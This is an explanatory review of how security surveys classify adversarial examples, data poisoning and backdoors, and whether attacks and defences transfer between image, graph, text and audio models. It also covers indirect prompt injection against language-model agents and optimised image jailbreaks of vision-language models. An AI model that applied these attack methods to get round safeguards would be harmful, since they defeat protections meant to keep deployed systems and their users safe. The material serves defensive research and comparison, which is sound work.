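# Security surveys of deep learning and whether attacks and defences transfer between images, graphs, text and audio

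## Attacks, defences and three meanings of transfer

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. Most recent work concerns deep learning, in which a neural network of many layers learns a task from examples. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of numbers or more, to lower its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the correct ones. Researchers developed many of the attacks and defences on image classifiers, which assign an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, give two reasons for this: people can easily see whether two images look alike, and image classifiers have a simpler structure than models for graphs or audio. Similar attacks exist for those other data types, but a defence built for images may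 not help there.

### Adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues give a well-known case in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign, and their classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

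Attacks can also affect everyday uses of graphs, text and audio. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between them, and a finance company can represent its customers as a graph to decide whom to trust. Xu and colleagues note that changing only a couple of links can mislead the model, which a fraudster could exploit. A few typos can fool a text classifier, and a faint noise under a recording can make a speech recogniser transcribe a command that no listener hears.

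Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an early case in its taxonomy of attacks. Researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on those messages then blocked more legitimate mail. Damage that broad shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, so it is much easier to notice than poisoning that changes the answer on only a handful of chosen inputs.

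A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model, often by poisoning. The model gives the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise. NIST dates the first such attack to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they had picked. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch in that class. Later triggers included sunglasses and earrings against face recognition, and an unnoticeable sound in live speech. An attacker who plants a backdoor through data has to tamper with the training set and later add the trigger to an input.

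### The formula for an adversarial example

The standard formula, in the notation of Xu and colleagues, is:

maximise L(θ, x′, y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The attacker searches all inputs x′ within distance ε of the original input x for the one on which the model does worst. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct answer and L for the loss. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. If distance means the largest change to any one pixel, a budget of 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255 lets the attacker make every pixel up to 8 steps lighter or darker.

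Attackers usually solve this with gradients. The gradient of the loss tells them, for each number in the input, which direction of change raises the loss and how steeply. They take a small step that way, pull the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out, and repeat, sometimes a thousand times. This procedure, projected gradient descent, is training turned around. Training holds the inputs fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss, while the attack holds the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it. (Adversarial training, a defence, nests the attacker's maximisation inside the trainer's minimisation.)

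There are two common variants. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer t and lowers the loss for t. In the other, the attacker has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that causes an error.

The formula applies beyond images. For audio, the distance can be the loudness of the added noise; for a graph, the number of changed links; and for text, some measure of how far the wording or meaning has moved. Data types differ in which x′ the attacker can choose, and that depends on how each kind of model takes in its input.

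### How four kinds of model turn input into output

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. A convolutional network, the classic design, applies small filters across the grid. Its early layers respond to local features such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The last layer produces one score per class, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the classifier returns the most probable class. The algorithm that computes gradients for training also gives the gradient for every pixel. Since a pixel can take almost any brightness, an attacker can apply that gradient to the image more or less directly.

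A graph network starts with a list of features for each node, such as the details of an account. In the graph convolutional network, each layer computes H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(ÂH⁽ˡ⁾W⁽ˡ⁾), where H is a table with one row per node, Â encodes which nodes are linked, W contains learned weights and σ is a simple non-linear function. Each node's new row is a transformed mixture of its own old row and those of its neighbours. After two layers, an account's classification also depends on its neighbours' neighbours, so an attacker can change it without altering the account itself.

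A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Its layers combine these lists so that each token's representation reflects the text before it. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A text classifier begins the same way but outputs one score per class. Gradients can be computed for the lists of numbers, but an attacker has to submit real text, and a slightly changed list generally doesn't correspond to any token.

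Speech recognition involves more stages. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes those in DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that takes 16,000 sound samples per second. A fixed pre-processing step converts the samples into 50 frames per second, each a summary of the frequencies present. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next, then gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. A decoder merges repeated symbols and then deletes blanks, so that the frames l, l, blank, o, c, k, k become "lock". Many frame sequences yield the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of theirs. Newer systems such as OpenAI's Whisper replace the last two stages with an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the transcript one token at a time, much as a language model does.

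### Threat models and adaptive attacks

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker who puts stickers on a street sign wants one specific misreading and can alter the sign but not the street behind it. A spammer who poisons a filter may control the text of some training messages but not their labels.

Attacks differ most sharply in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box is a looser term. NIST uses it for any partial knowledge, whereas Xu and colleagues use it for an attacker who needs the model only while training a generator of adversarial examples. A black-box attacker often builds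 a stand-in for the model, called a surrogate, and prepares the attack on that. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2019) calls it a substitute model and notes that several kinds of attack benefit from one. Surrogates are one reason to test defences against white-box attackers even when the real model is secret.

Defences also change what attackers do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the usual definition of an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and is limited only by the threat model. Suppose a defence adds a processing step that has no useful gradient. Ordinary gradient attacks fail, and the model looks robust although adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows about the step can replace it with a smooth approximation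 when computing gradients, and the attack works again.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen published defences, one of them for speech, and circumvented every one. The designers of nearly all these defences had already tested them against attacks they considered adaptive, but often they had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. In text, adaptive attacks defeated all eight defences covered in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). These defences were meant to stop language-model agents from following instructions that an attacker hides in material the agents read.

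It now looks possible to automate some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could, because each attack needs tuning to its defence. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an AI agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises and 9 of 51 defences in their original research code. Agents have since become much better at programming, so today's would probably break more of the 51.

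Uneven testing is a particular hazard when comparing data types, since a defence can seem to transfer from images to text only because nobody has attacked the text version as hard. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, discusses four defences for text and multimodal models that borrow from diffusion, a technique for generating images by removing noise. None of the four had been tested against an attacker who computes gradients through the cleaning step, although researchers have run this test on the image versions.

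### Example transfer, method transfer and cross-input attacks

The literature uses "transfer" in three easily confused ways. Example transfer means that an adversarial example made against one model also fools another. Method transfer means that an attack or defence designed for one data type also works on another. A cross-input attack enters through one input channel of a model and changes how the model handles another channel or the whole task.

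Whisper provides a clear example of a cross-input attack. A text tag sets whether the model transcribes speech or translates it into English. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) left that tag on "transcribe" and played about five seconds of optimised sound before each recording. With French speech, Whisper then produced English about 98% of the time. For almost every recording, the sound either switched the task completely or had no effect.

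Each kind of transfer can occur without the others. In a case of method transfer, Carlini and Wagner adapted an optimisation attack from images to the speech recogniser DeepSpeech by replacing the loss for a class with the loss for a whole phrase and computing gradients back through the pre-processing. The attack succeeded for all ten wrong phrases chosen for each of 100 recordings, with added noise on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of attacks on voice systems, found that audio examples made with gradients almost never fooled a second recogniser, even one with the same architecture, training data and random seed. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes this and reports successful transfer from DeepSpeech to a commercial Microsoft system. *TransferBreaker*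 (2026) describes the outcome as highly dependent on architecture. These results at least show that a method can transfer to audio without any guarantee that its examples will transfer between recognisers. Cross-input attacks do not arise here because DeepSpeech accepts only sound.

The fast gradient sign method is a case of example transfer without method transfer. It takes a single step, changing every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The resulting images often fool classifiers other than the one the attacker used. When Carlini and Wagner tried the same step on DeepSpeech, it could garble a transcript but could not produce a phrase of their choosing, because the loss stopped decreasing well before the target was reached. Both attacks use only one input channel, so transfer between channels does not arise here either.

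In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 models that take text and pictures as input and answer in text. They used gradients to optimise images as jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get a model to give harmful help. Every optimised image worked on the model it was optimised against, but almost none worked on another model unless the two were near copies. They also tried optimising against several models at once, which had produced transferable attacks on text models and image classifiers. An image optimised against eight models jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group. The basic gradient method therefore carried over to these models, but optimising against several at once did not make the attacks transfer between them.

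Whether jailbreaks transfer between models seems to depend a good deal on the input channel. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports text jailbreaks that transfer between models from the same suite. The failure of image jailbreaks to transfer is not universal, since *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents an image that works across models.

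How far security research on images applies to graphs, text and audio is mainly a question of method transfer. Example transfer matters too, because it determines what a black-box attacker can do and therefore which defences are worth adapting. Abdullah and colleagues argue that designers built most image defences against attackers who exploit example transfer. If such attackers rarely succeed against speech models, speech researchers should worry first about attacks that distort the sound signal itself, which already work without access to the model. Example transfer also affects testing, because if examples rarely transfer between models anyway, stopping transferred examples is weak evidence that a defence works.

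Cross-input attacks matter because protecting each channel separately does not cover what one channel can do to another. A defence could transfer from images to text without loss and still leave a model that accepts both open to attack. For example, a filter on Whisper's text prompt would not have flagged the tag.

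## How security surveys organise the field

Surveys sort hundreds of attacks and defences into categories, and those categories affect which methods a reader compares. A chapter on poisoning may put attacks on images, graphs and speech side by side, while a survey of graph security covers only graphs. Few survey authors test whether a method works on another data type, but how they arrange the literature usually implies a view on whether it does.

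### By type of attack

He et al. studied 245 publications, mainly on image classification, speech recognition, language processing and malware detection, and sorted the attacks into four types. In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by sending it inputs and learning from the outputs. In model inversion, the attacker works back from the model to its training data, for example to find out whether the data included a particular person's record. The other two types are poisoning and what they call adversarial attacks, meaning adversarial examples. About 47% of the publications concern adversarial attacks.

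They describe each type as a workflow. In the workflow for adversarial examples, no step depends on the data type, which appears only in the "Application" column of their comparison table. They also conclude that adversarial examples are widespread across continuous and discrete inputs of fixed or variable size. This suggests one attack with many applications, so a method developed for one data type should work on others with some adjustment.

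Their evidence is spread much less evenly across data types. Of the 66 papers on adversarial attacks, 28 concern images, 9 text, 8 malware, 6 speech and 5 graph networks. The comparison table covers 33 attacks: 20 on images, 8 on malware, 3 on speech, 2 on text and none on graphs. He and colleagues give formulas for nine image attacks and describe the work on other data types briefly in prose.

The surveys arrange defences by the attack each one is meant to stop. A reader who wants to protect a speech recogniser from adversarial examples finds eight families of defence, with little indication of which apply to sound. Several of the example defences reduce colour depth, delete random pixels or resize the picture. Compression has an obvious counterpart in audio, but the counterpart of deleting pixels is less clear.

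Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, also organise the field around attacks, but sort them by stage. They borrow five stages, starting with reconnaissance, from the study of advanced persistent threats, which are long campaigns by well-funded attackers, such as the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope defenders will combine measures from different stages instead of relying on one.

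Zhou and colleagues count poisoning as a kind of adversarial attack, whereas He and colleagues treat the two as separate. The 47% figure would be higher under the broader definition, so the shares of the literature that different surveys report are comparable only if their definitions match.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy separates predictive from generative AI, then sorts attacks largely by the attacker's goal: to make a system unavailable, corrupt its outputs, extract private information or, with generative models, misuse it. Neither division depends on data type. Different data types appear in the examples, and the same discussion covers backdoors in speech and image models.

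### By data type

Xu and colleagues take images as the standard case. They use image classifiers to explain three families of defence: hiding the gradients, training the model to withstand attack, and detecting adversarial examples before classification. They then cover graphs, followed by audio and text in a single section. They give malware a paragraph among miscellaneous tasks, whereas He and colleagues treat it as one of their four main areas.

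The later sections are mostly about attacks. Xu and colleagues give each of five graph attacks its own subsection but cover graph defences in three sentences. They report that many graph defences follow image defences, cite two papers that use adversarial training, and rate the resulting robustness as "moderate". They don't give an accuracy figure, an attack or a perturbation budget, so readers can't compare this rating with the same method's results on images. For speech, they describe one attack, Carlini and Wagner's on DeepSpeech, and no defence.

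Xu and colleagues cover each data type in a separate section, but they often present the work on graphs and speech as adaptations of image work. For example, they point out that a well-known graph attack by Zügner and colleagues has an objective similar to that of an earlier image attack. This implies that researchers can start from an image method and change the parts that don't work on the new data. Many attacks do seem to have been developed this way, but three sentences on defences are hardly enough to show that the approach works for them too.

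### One data type at a time

The attack by Zügner and colleagues also shows what a specialised survey can add. The survey by He and colleagues cites the attack in its chapters on poisoning and on adversarial attacks. Both placements are reasonable, because in many graph tasks the nodes to be classified are already part of the graph during training. An attacker who changes the links around such a node therefore alters a test input and the training data at once.

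Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, cover both cases with one formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

maximise Σ L(f(c, Ĝ; θ\*), y) over Ĝ in Φ(G), where θ\* minimises Σ L(f(c, G′; θ), y)

Here c is the item to be classified (a node, a link or a whole graph), y is its correct label, Φ(G) is the set of altered graphs the attacker may choose from, and Ĝ is the one chosen. The second part describes training on a graph G′. If G′ is the original graph, the model is already fixed and the attack is an adversarial example. If G′ is the altered graph, the attacker has to anticipate how the alterations will affect training, and the attack is poisoning.

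Sun and colleagues' later revision of their survey lists 41 works on graph defences, 28 of them for graph neural networks. Xu and colleagues' treatment of the subject is therefore brief partly because they were writing early. Still, Sun and colleagues write that no existing work can show which attack or defence is best for a given task, because papers differ in goals and data. They see a shared benchmark as the only remedy.

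*Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) sorts attacks on text by the unit the attacker changes. At the character level, researchers put a dot or a space inside offensive words and got lower toxicity scores from Perspective, a comment filter by Google and Jigsaw. At the word level, an attack made a classifier label a hostile film review positive by replacing "terrible" with "horrific" and making a few similar swaps. Sentence-level attacks insert new sentences, and multi-level attacks combine several of these changes.

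Unlike these categories, which are specific to text, the ones Huq and Pervin use for defences come from image research. They divide defences into changes to training or inputs, changes to the network, and add-on networks, following a 2018 survey of computer vision by Akhtar and Mian. They borrowed this scheme even though they wrote their survey of text partly because they found Xu and colleagues too focused on images. The three categories may be broad enough to fit any data type, in which case a defence's category is little guide to whether it will transfer.

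Abdullah and colleagues limit their review of voice systems to adversarial examples. They classify attacks by which parts of the recognition process the attacker knows about, from pre-processing to decoding, and by whether the sound reaches the system as a file, through the air or over a telephone line. The route matters because a loudspeaker or a phone network can destroy carefully optimised noise. Unlike most survey authors, they argue explicitly that work on images does not simply transfer to audio.

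The most detailed scheme here covers only vision. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, classify backdoors by:

- when the attacker plants the backdoor
- what kind of trigger activates it
- whether the poisoned examples carry false labels
- how the model represents the backdoor internally
- which task the model performs

The surveys group defences the same way as attacks, so that a reader can match a defence to the attacks it might stop. They also warn that defences for whole-image classification don't automatically work for models that locate objects or label every pixel. All these models take images as input but produce different outputs, so a defence can fail to transfer even within one data type. This suggests that some apparent differences between images and speech are due to the difference between classification and transcription.

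A survey of only one data type can't show on its own whether a method transfers to another, but it can show which distinctions a general survey has left out.

### By route of transfer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Boundaries*, make transfer itself the organising idea. They cover seven kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, backdoors and poisoning, and define six routes by which an attack can reach beyond its first target:

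- **Cross-instance:** one perturbation works on many inputs.
- **Cross-domain:** an attack prepared on one dataset works against a model trained on another dataset for the same task.
- **Cross-model:** an attack prepared on one model works on another.
- **Cross-task:** techniques for one task, such as classification, work against a model that does something else, such as object detection.
- **Cross-hardware:** the attacker uses one device to attack a different one.
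- **Cross-modality:** an attack designed with one data type affects another.

Huq and Pervin, like many others, use "domain" to mean a type of data, such as images or text, which can confuse readers.

Cross-modality looks like the route most relevant to method transfer, but its examples vary in kind. In one, researchers fooled video classifiers with perturbations that an image model had computed for single frames, which is example transfer between two closely related data types. In another, a patch of a carefully chosen shape misled object detectors that used either infrared or ordinary cameras. A third is a backdoor that an attacker can plant by poisoning only the images or only the text in a training set, so that one channel affects the other. The heading also includes VoiceListener, which reconstructs speech from a phone's motion sensors and doesn't mislead a model.

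None of the six routes is specifically for method transfer. The cross-task route comes closest, since Wang and colleagues define it by the reuse of techniques, but it concerns a change of task. An attack that worked on images and was then redesigned for speech could easily go unclassified, because it may use neither the original examples nor the original model.

How they chose papers also limits what their survey can show. They searched for terms such as "transferable attack" and "cross modality", then selected papers partly for empirical evidence of transfer. Experiments in which transfer failed, like those of Schaeffer and colleagues on image jailbreaks, would be unlikely to meet that criterion. The survey is good evidence that each route exists, but it can't show how often an attack succeeds.

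Wang and colleagues also list 46 entries for earlier surveys, with the field each one covers. Of the seven they label simply as surveys of adversarial attacks, six focus on a particular field such as vision, language or graphs. Of the eight on backdoors, seven are marked "General". Researchers may regard backdoors as more uniform across data types because they all exploit training, or there may not yet have been enough work outside images to fill specialised surveys. None of the 46 entries is marked as a survey of speech or audio, but the list is selective and omits the one by Abdullah and colleagues.

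### By combined models

Attacks are harder to classify by data type when large models accept several. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses matrices whose columns give the data type the attacker manipulates and whose rows give the data type affected. They cover text, audio, images and video, but not graphs. The paper has one matrix each for optimised inputs, poisoning or backdoors, and two kinds of privacy attack. Across the four matrices, 17 of the 48 cells where the two data types differ contain published research. Eight of those 17 concern optimised inputs, and none concern model inversion, one of the privacy attacks.

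A filled cell doesn't always mean that an attack crossed between input channels. Kapoor and colleagues count ordinary attacks on speech recognisers as audio attacks that affect text, because a recogniser outputs text. An attack on DeepSpeech, which accepts only sound, therefore sits in the same cell as attacks on language models that accept both text and audio. For some empty cells, they openly assume that methods transfer. For example, they found no video research on membership inference, which reveals whether an example was in the training data, but suggest that ideas from images may carry over.

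They briefly discuss defences that intervene in the training data, the training process or the finished system. They call the literature on defences fragmented and leave a proper survey of it to future work.

*Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers audio, speech and video, with chapters on adversarial examples, backdoors and jailbreaks. The 2019 schemes had no category for jailbreaks, and the newer surveys classify them differently. Wen and colleagues treat them as a separate category, while Kapoor and colleagues introduce them as a common form of cross-modal attack, although a jailbreak can consist entirely of text sent to a text model.

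Wen and colleagues emphasise multimodal large language models, but much of their evidence is about older or narrower systems. Of the 25 entries in their table of adversarial attacks, 16 concern speech recognition and only three are classed as attacks on multimodal large language models. Most of the evidence in a survey of large models can therefore be about single-purpose models, and whether those findings transfer to large models is a separate question.

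The 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* comes closer to studying method transfer directly, because it covers a single technique across data types.

### Where a speech backdoor belongs

An attacker could poison a speech recogniser's training data so that a certain background noise makes the recogniser transcribe a command the attacker chose. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar published attack, in which background noise activates the backdoor during normal use. The table shows where the hypothetical attack would fall in each scheme.

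| Scheme | Place for the attack | What a reader finds beside it |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Poisoning, under "injecting confused data" | Backdoors in image and graph models |
| Zhou and colleagues | Poisoning, as a type that also needs a trigger at test time | Other ways to corrupt training data |
| NIST | Poisoning, as a backdoor | Patches, sunglasses and earrings as triggers |
| Xu and colleagues | Audio and text, which has no heading for poisoning | Adversarial examples for speech and text |
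| Abdullah and colleagues | Outside the main scheme, as an open problem | A call for research on poisoning and privacy |
| Abbasi and colleagues | Outside the survey, which covers only vision | Image backdoors with comparable kinds of trigger |
| Wang and colleagues | Backdoors, with a route only if the attack carries over to something else | Attacks that share the same route |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Audio backdoors, and again under audio affecting text | Backdoors in models that combine audio, video and text |
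| Wen and colleagues | Backdoors in audio-visual models | Adversarial examples and jailbreaks for similar models |

A defender would get different ideas from different surveys. The survey by He and colleagues would direct them to general poisoning defences, including one that searches for triggers among possible pixel values. Abbasi and colleagues exclude speech, but their categories fit the attack rather well. Background noise resembles a blended image trigger, and a change of pitch, which another speech backdoor uses, resembles a geometric transformation. These similarities are a reason to try the matching image defences, but they don't show that those defences work. According to Wen and colleagues, a survey of voice backdoors by Yan and colleagues examines whether image defences could transfer to audio, because effective audio defences were lacking.

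The surveys also disagree about whether such attacks existed. In 2020 Abdullah and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had proposed a poisoning attack on speech. A survey by He and colleagues describes one by Liu and colleagues, who took a public model, worked backwards from the network to find a trigger, retrained the model to respond to it and imagined republishing the result. The attack worked on speech, faces and text. The disagreement may partly be about definitions, since Abdullah and colleagues define poisoning as adding audio to the training data, whereas Liu's attacker retrains a finished model. Abbasi and colleagues would probably make the same distinction, since they separate poisoned data from direct changes to a model.

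### Why a survey table is not a controlled test

Different success rates in a survey's table don't necessarily mean that one data type is easier to attack than another. In the table by He and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's speech attack has a success rate of 100%, while DeepWordBug, an attack on film reviews, has 51.8%. But the speech attacker had full (white-box) access to the model and the text attacker didn't. The attacks also used different datasets, and the speech attack limited the largest change to the sound, while DeepWordBug limited the number of changes to the text. The only other text attack in the table was white-box and has a success rate of 100%, so the gap between the two text attacks is as wide as the gap between DeepWordBug and the speech attack.

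Success rates in the table can be misleading even when two rows share a dataset and a model. Two image attacks on the Inception v3 classifier, both tested with ImageNet pictures, have success rates of 24% and 100%. The basic iterative method (24%) clips each pixel after every step to limit the change, while Carlini and Wagner's image attack (100%) has no fixed limit in the formula He and colleagues give. For an attack without a limit, the size of the change it needed is more informative than its success rate. The table lists how distance is measured, but not the size of the change or the limit on it.

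The table of poisoning attacks has similar problems. The poisoned share of the training data ranges from 0.15% to 100% in the rows that report it, and is blank for BadNets, the backdoor attack with the highest success rate (99%). One attack on graph-based learning used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and He and colleagues list its application as "image". The table has no rows for speech or text, although they mention attacks on both in their prose.

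The same table entry can mean different things for different data types. One column records whether an attack works in the real world, which for images means surviving changes in lighting, viewpoint and camera. He et al. marked every text and malware attack "Yes" because those attacks don't face such physical changes. The column therefore shows all ten text and malware attacks working in the real world, against 2 of 20 image attacks, and a reader might conclude that images are unusually hard to attack in practice.

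Wen and colleagues explain that researchers calculate attack success rates differently for adversarial examples, backdoors and jailbreaks. For adversarial examples, they describe success as any incorrect prediction, but their formula counts only the answer the attacker wanted. The difference can be large in speech recognition, where causing one wrong word is far easier than producing a chosen sentence. For object detectors, Abbasi and colleagues count whatever misbehaviour the attacker intended, such as a missed object.

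Many of the numbers needed for a fair comparison were never published. Abdullah and colleagues tabulate 18 attacks on voice systems, but they found no figure for the number of queries for 13 of them, and no figure for the time needed to make an example for 13. They emailed the researchers to fill some of the other gaps. For many attacks, the table records that the designers hadn't tested whether the attack transfers but believed it wouldn't. Their table of defences has five entries, and every value is unknown in the two columns for how much each defence increases the resources an attacker needs.

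A controlled test of a defence would keep the attacker's goal and knowledge the same and put equal effort into adapting the attack to each data type. It would also need comparable limits on how much the attacker can change the input, which is harder because brightness steps, decibels, links and words have no common unit. Matching how noticeable the changes are to people might work for images and sound. For graphs, Xu and colleagues report no agreement on what counts as an unnoticeable change.

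A more practical design would measure each model with and without the defence over a range of perturbation budgets. Researchers could then compare how much the defence helps within each data type, without equating eight brightness steps with some number of altered words. The tasks would still differ, so comparing image classification with speech transcription would be weaker than comparing it with the classification of short spoken commands.

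Survey tables are still useful for finding experiments and spotting combinations that few people have tried. But an empty cell needs checking, because it may mean that nobody ran the experiment, that someone ran it unsuccessfully and didn't publish the result, or that the survey's authors missed the paper.

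## The case for general defences and the case for separate ones

Researchers who hope for general defences and those who want a separate defence for each data type mostly agree about how the models work but disagree about which facts matter. On the general view, images, graphs, text and audio pose one security problem, so a good defence needs only small adjustments to move between them. On the separate view, the differences between data types affect the parts of a defence that make it effective. On a third, conditional view, transfer depends on features of the model and the task that often, but not always, accompany a data type. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and several papers contain arguments for more than one.

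### Why one defence might work everywhere

The general view starts from the attacker's problem. In a slightly broader form than before, it is:

maximise L(θ, x′, y) over x′ in A(x)

Here A(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use in place of x. For an image, it might contain every picture within eight brightness steps of the original, and for a graph, every version with up to five changed links. The loss and the set vary with the data type, but the structure of the problem stays the same. Even Abdullah and colleagues, who argue that speech needs separate treatment, describe attacks on speech recognisers with a formula from early image research, in which the attacker minimises l(f(x + δ), t) + c‖δ‖. The change is δ, the answer the attacker wants is t, and c is the weight given to the size of the change. Attacks that use no gradients fit this structure too. In *A Modularized Approach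 to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that a genetic algorithm also needs an objective function to score its candidates.

Adversarial training follows from the same formula. Sun and colleagues obtain their version for graphs by putting a minimisation around their attack formula. A defender who can specify and search A(x) could therefore use one training procedure for every data type.

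The next premise is that networks turn all inputs into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and process them in much the same way whatever the numbers represent. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) defines a deep network as a function with parameters that maps n numbers to probabilities over M classes. This definition does not depend on the data type. If the weakness lies in the processing that all data types share, fixing that processing should help with any input.

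Many defences do act only on the machinery or on what comes out of it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorMBTI*, built a benchmark for backdoors in image, text and audio models, and they had to decide which defences were worth including. They give three reasons for expecting a defence to carry over:

- **A general principle.** Some defences measure the randomness of a model's answers, which is possible for any classifier.
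- **A common technique.** Fine-tuning continues a model's training on clean examples, and pruning removes parts of the network that seem to serve the backdoor. Developers already use both techniques on all kinds of model.
- **An observed regularity.** Backdoored models tend to be unusually sensitive to small perturbations, so a defender can look for the channels in the network that amplify them most.

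Yu and colleagues make their broadest claim about fine-tuning, which they call independent of both the model and the data. The defender needs clean examples of the right type of data, but the procedure is ordinary training.

The last premise concerns backdoors. An attacker usually wants a trigger that works on any input, so the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the input, whether it is a word in a review or a patch on a photograph. Gao and colleagues exploit this strength in STRIP-ViTA, a detector they developed from an earlier one for images. It makes many copies of an incoming input, perturbs each copy heavily in a different way, and runs them all through the model. Replacing a large share of the words in a clean film review should change the model's answer or at least its confidence, but if the review contains a trigger word, the answer should stay the same as long as that word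 survives.

The detector measures this with Shannon entropy. For one perturbed copy, the entropy is:

H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. Suppose there are ten classes. If the model is completely unsure, H is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If it gives 99% to one class and divides the rest equally among the other nine, H is about 0.11 bits. The detector adds up the entropies of all the copies and flags the input if the total is suspiciously low. An attacker could weaken the trigger to avoid this, but it would then fail more often.

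This is probably the best argument for general defences, because it rests on what the attacker wants rather than what the input looks like. But it has limits. A backdoor that responds only to some inputs needn't dominate the others, so Gao and colleagues concentrate on triggers that work on any input. Their method also still depends on the type of input, because they had to design new perturbations for text and audio, although its test uses only the output. They report low error rates for images, text and audio, while Yu and colleagues found more uneven results across a wider set of defences. Neither group tested graphs.

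For speech, Chen and colleagues argue more broadly that image and speech recognisers are both perceptual systems, with similar stages for receiving, processing and recognising a signal. Like speech systems, image systems prepare their input, filtering out noise and shrinking pictures to a fixed size. Attackers can hide a second picture that appears only at the smaller size, and Chen and colleagues suggest that reducing a recording's sampling rate might allow a similar attack. They add that attackers in both fields can counter physical distortion by optimising an example over many simulated conditions, such as camera angles for images or echoes for sound.

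However, problems that share a formula may not share a solution. Chess and noughts and crosses are both searches for the best move, but a program can play noughts and crosses perfectly by listing every position, and chess has too many positions for that. The case for separate defences is largely that most of the difficulty lies in A(x), which the general formula treats as a detail to fill in.

### Discrete changes in text and graphs

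An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter but can't add a fraction of a word to a sentence, and a link between two accounts in a graph either exists or doesn't. Xu and colleagues warn that gradient methods from image research may therefore be invalid for changes to a graph's links. Sun and colleagues name this discreteness as one of two main reasons why image research is hard to apply to graphs.

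If an attacker may replace each word of a 20-word sentence with any of 8 synonyms, each position has 9 options, including the original word. That gives 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, possible sentences, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 385 years. Graphs offer even more options. Cora, a citation network used in many graph studies, has 2,708 nodes and so 3,665,278 pairs. An attacker who flips five of those pairs, adding a link where there is none and removing it where there is one, can produce about 5.5 × 10³⁰ different graphs.

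These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and a budget of 8 brightness steps leaves up to 17 values for each. That allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images, vastly more than the sentences or the graphs. Attackers cope because the gradient gives a good estimate of the effect of any small change. One brightness step is 1/255 of the full scale, whereas adding a link changes an entry in the table of links from 0 to 1. The relative error of a gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the step, so if the two functions curve equally, the error is about 255 times larger for the link. Replacing a word is also a large step, because there is no valid text halfway between a word and its synonym.

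Discreteness is a problem for defenders because adversarial training repeats the attacker's search many times. One shortcut is to alter the vectors that represent the words rather than the words themselves. Xu and colleagues describe a method by Miyato and colleagues that does this, and note that it never changes the sentence. The model then trains on vectors that no text can produce. This may still help, but only if the altered vectors cover the ones that real substitutions produce, which the method doesn't ensure.

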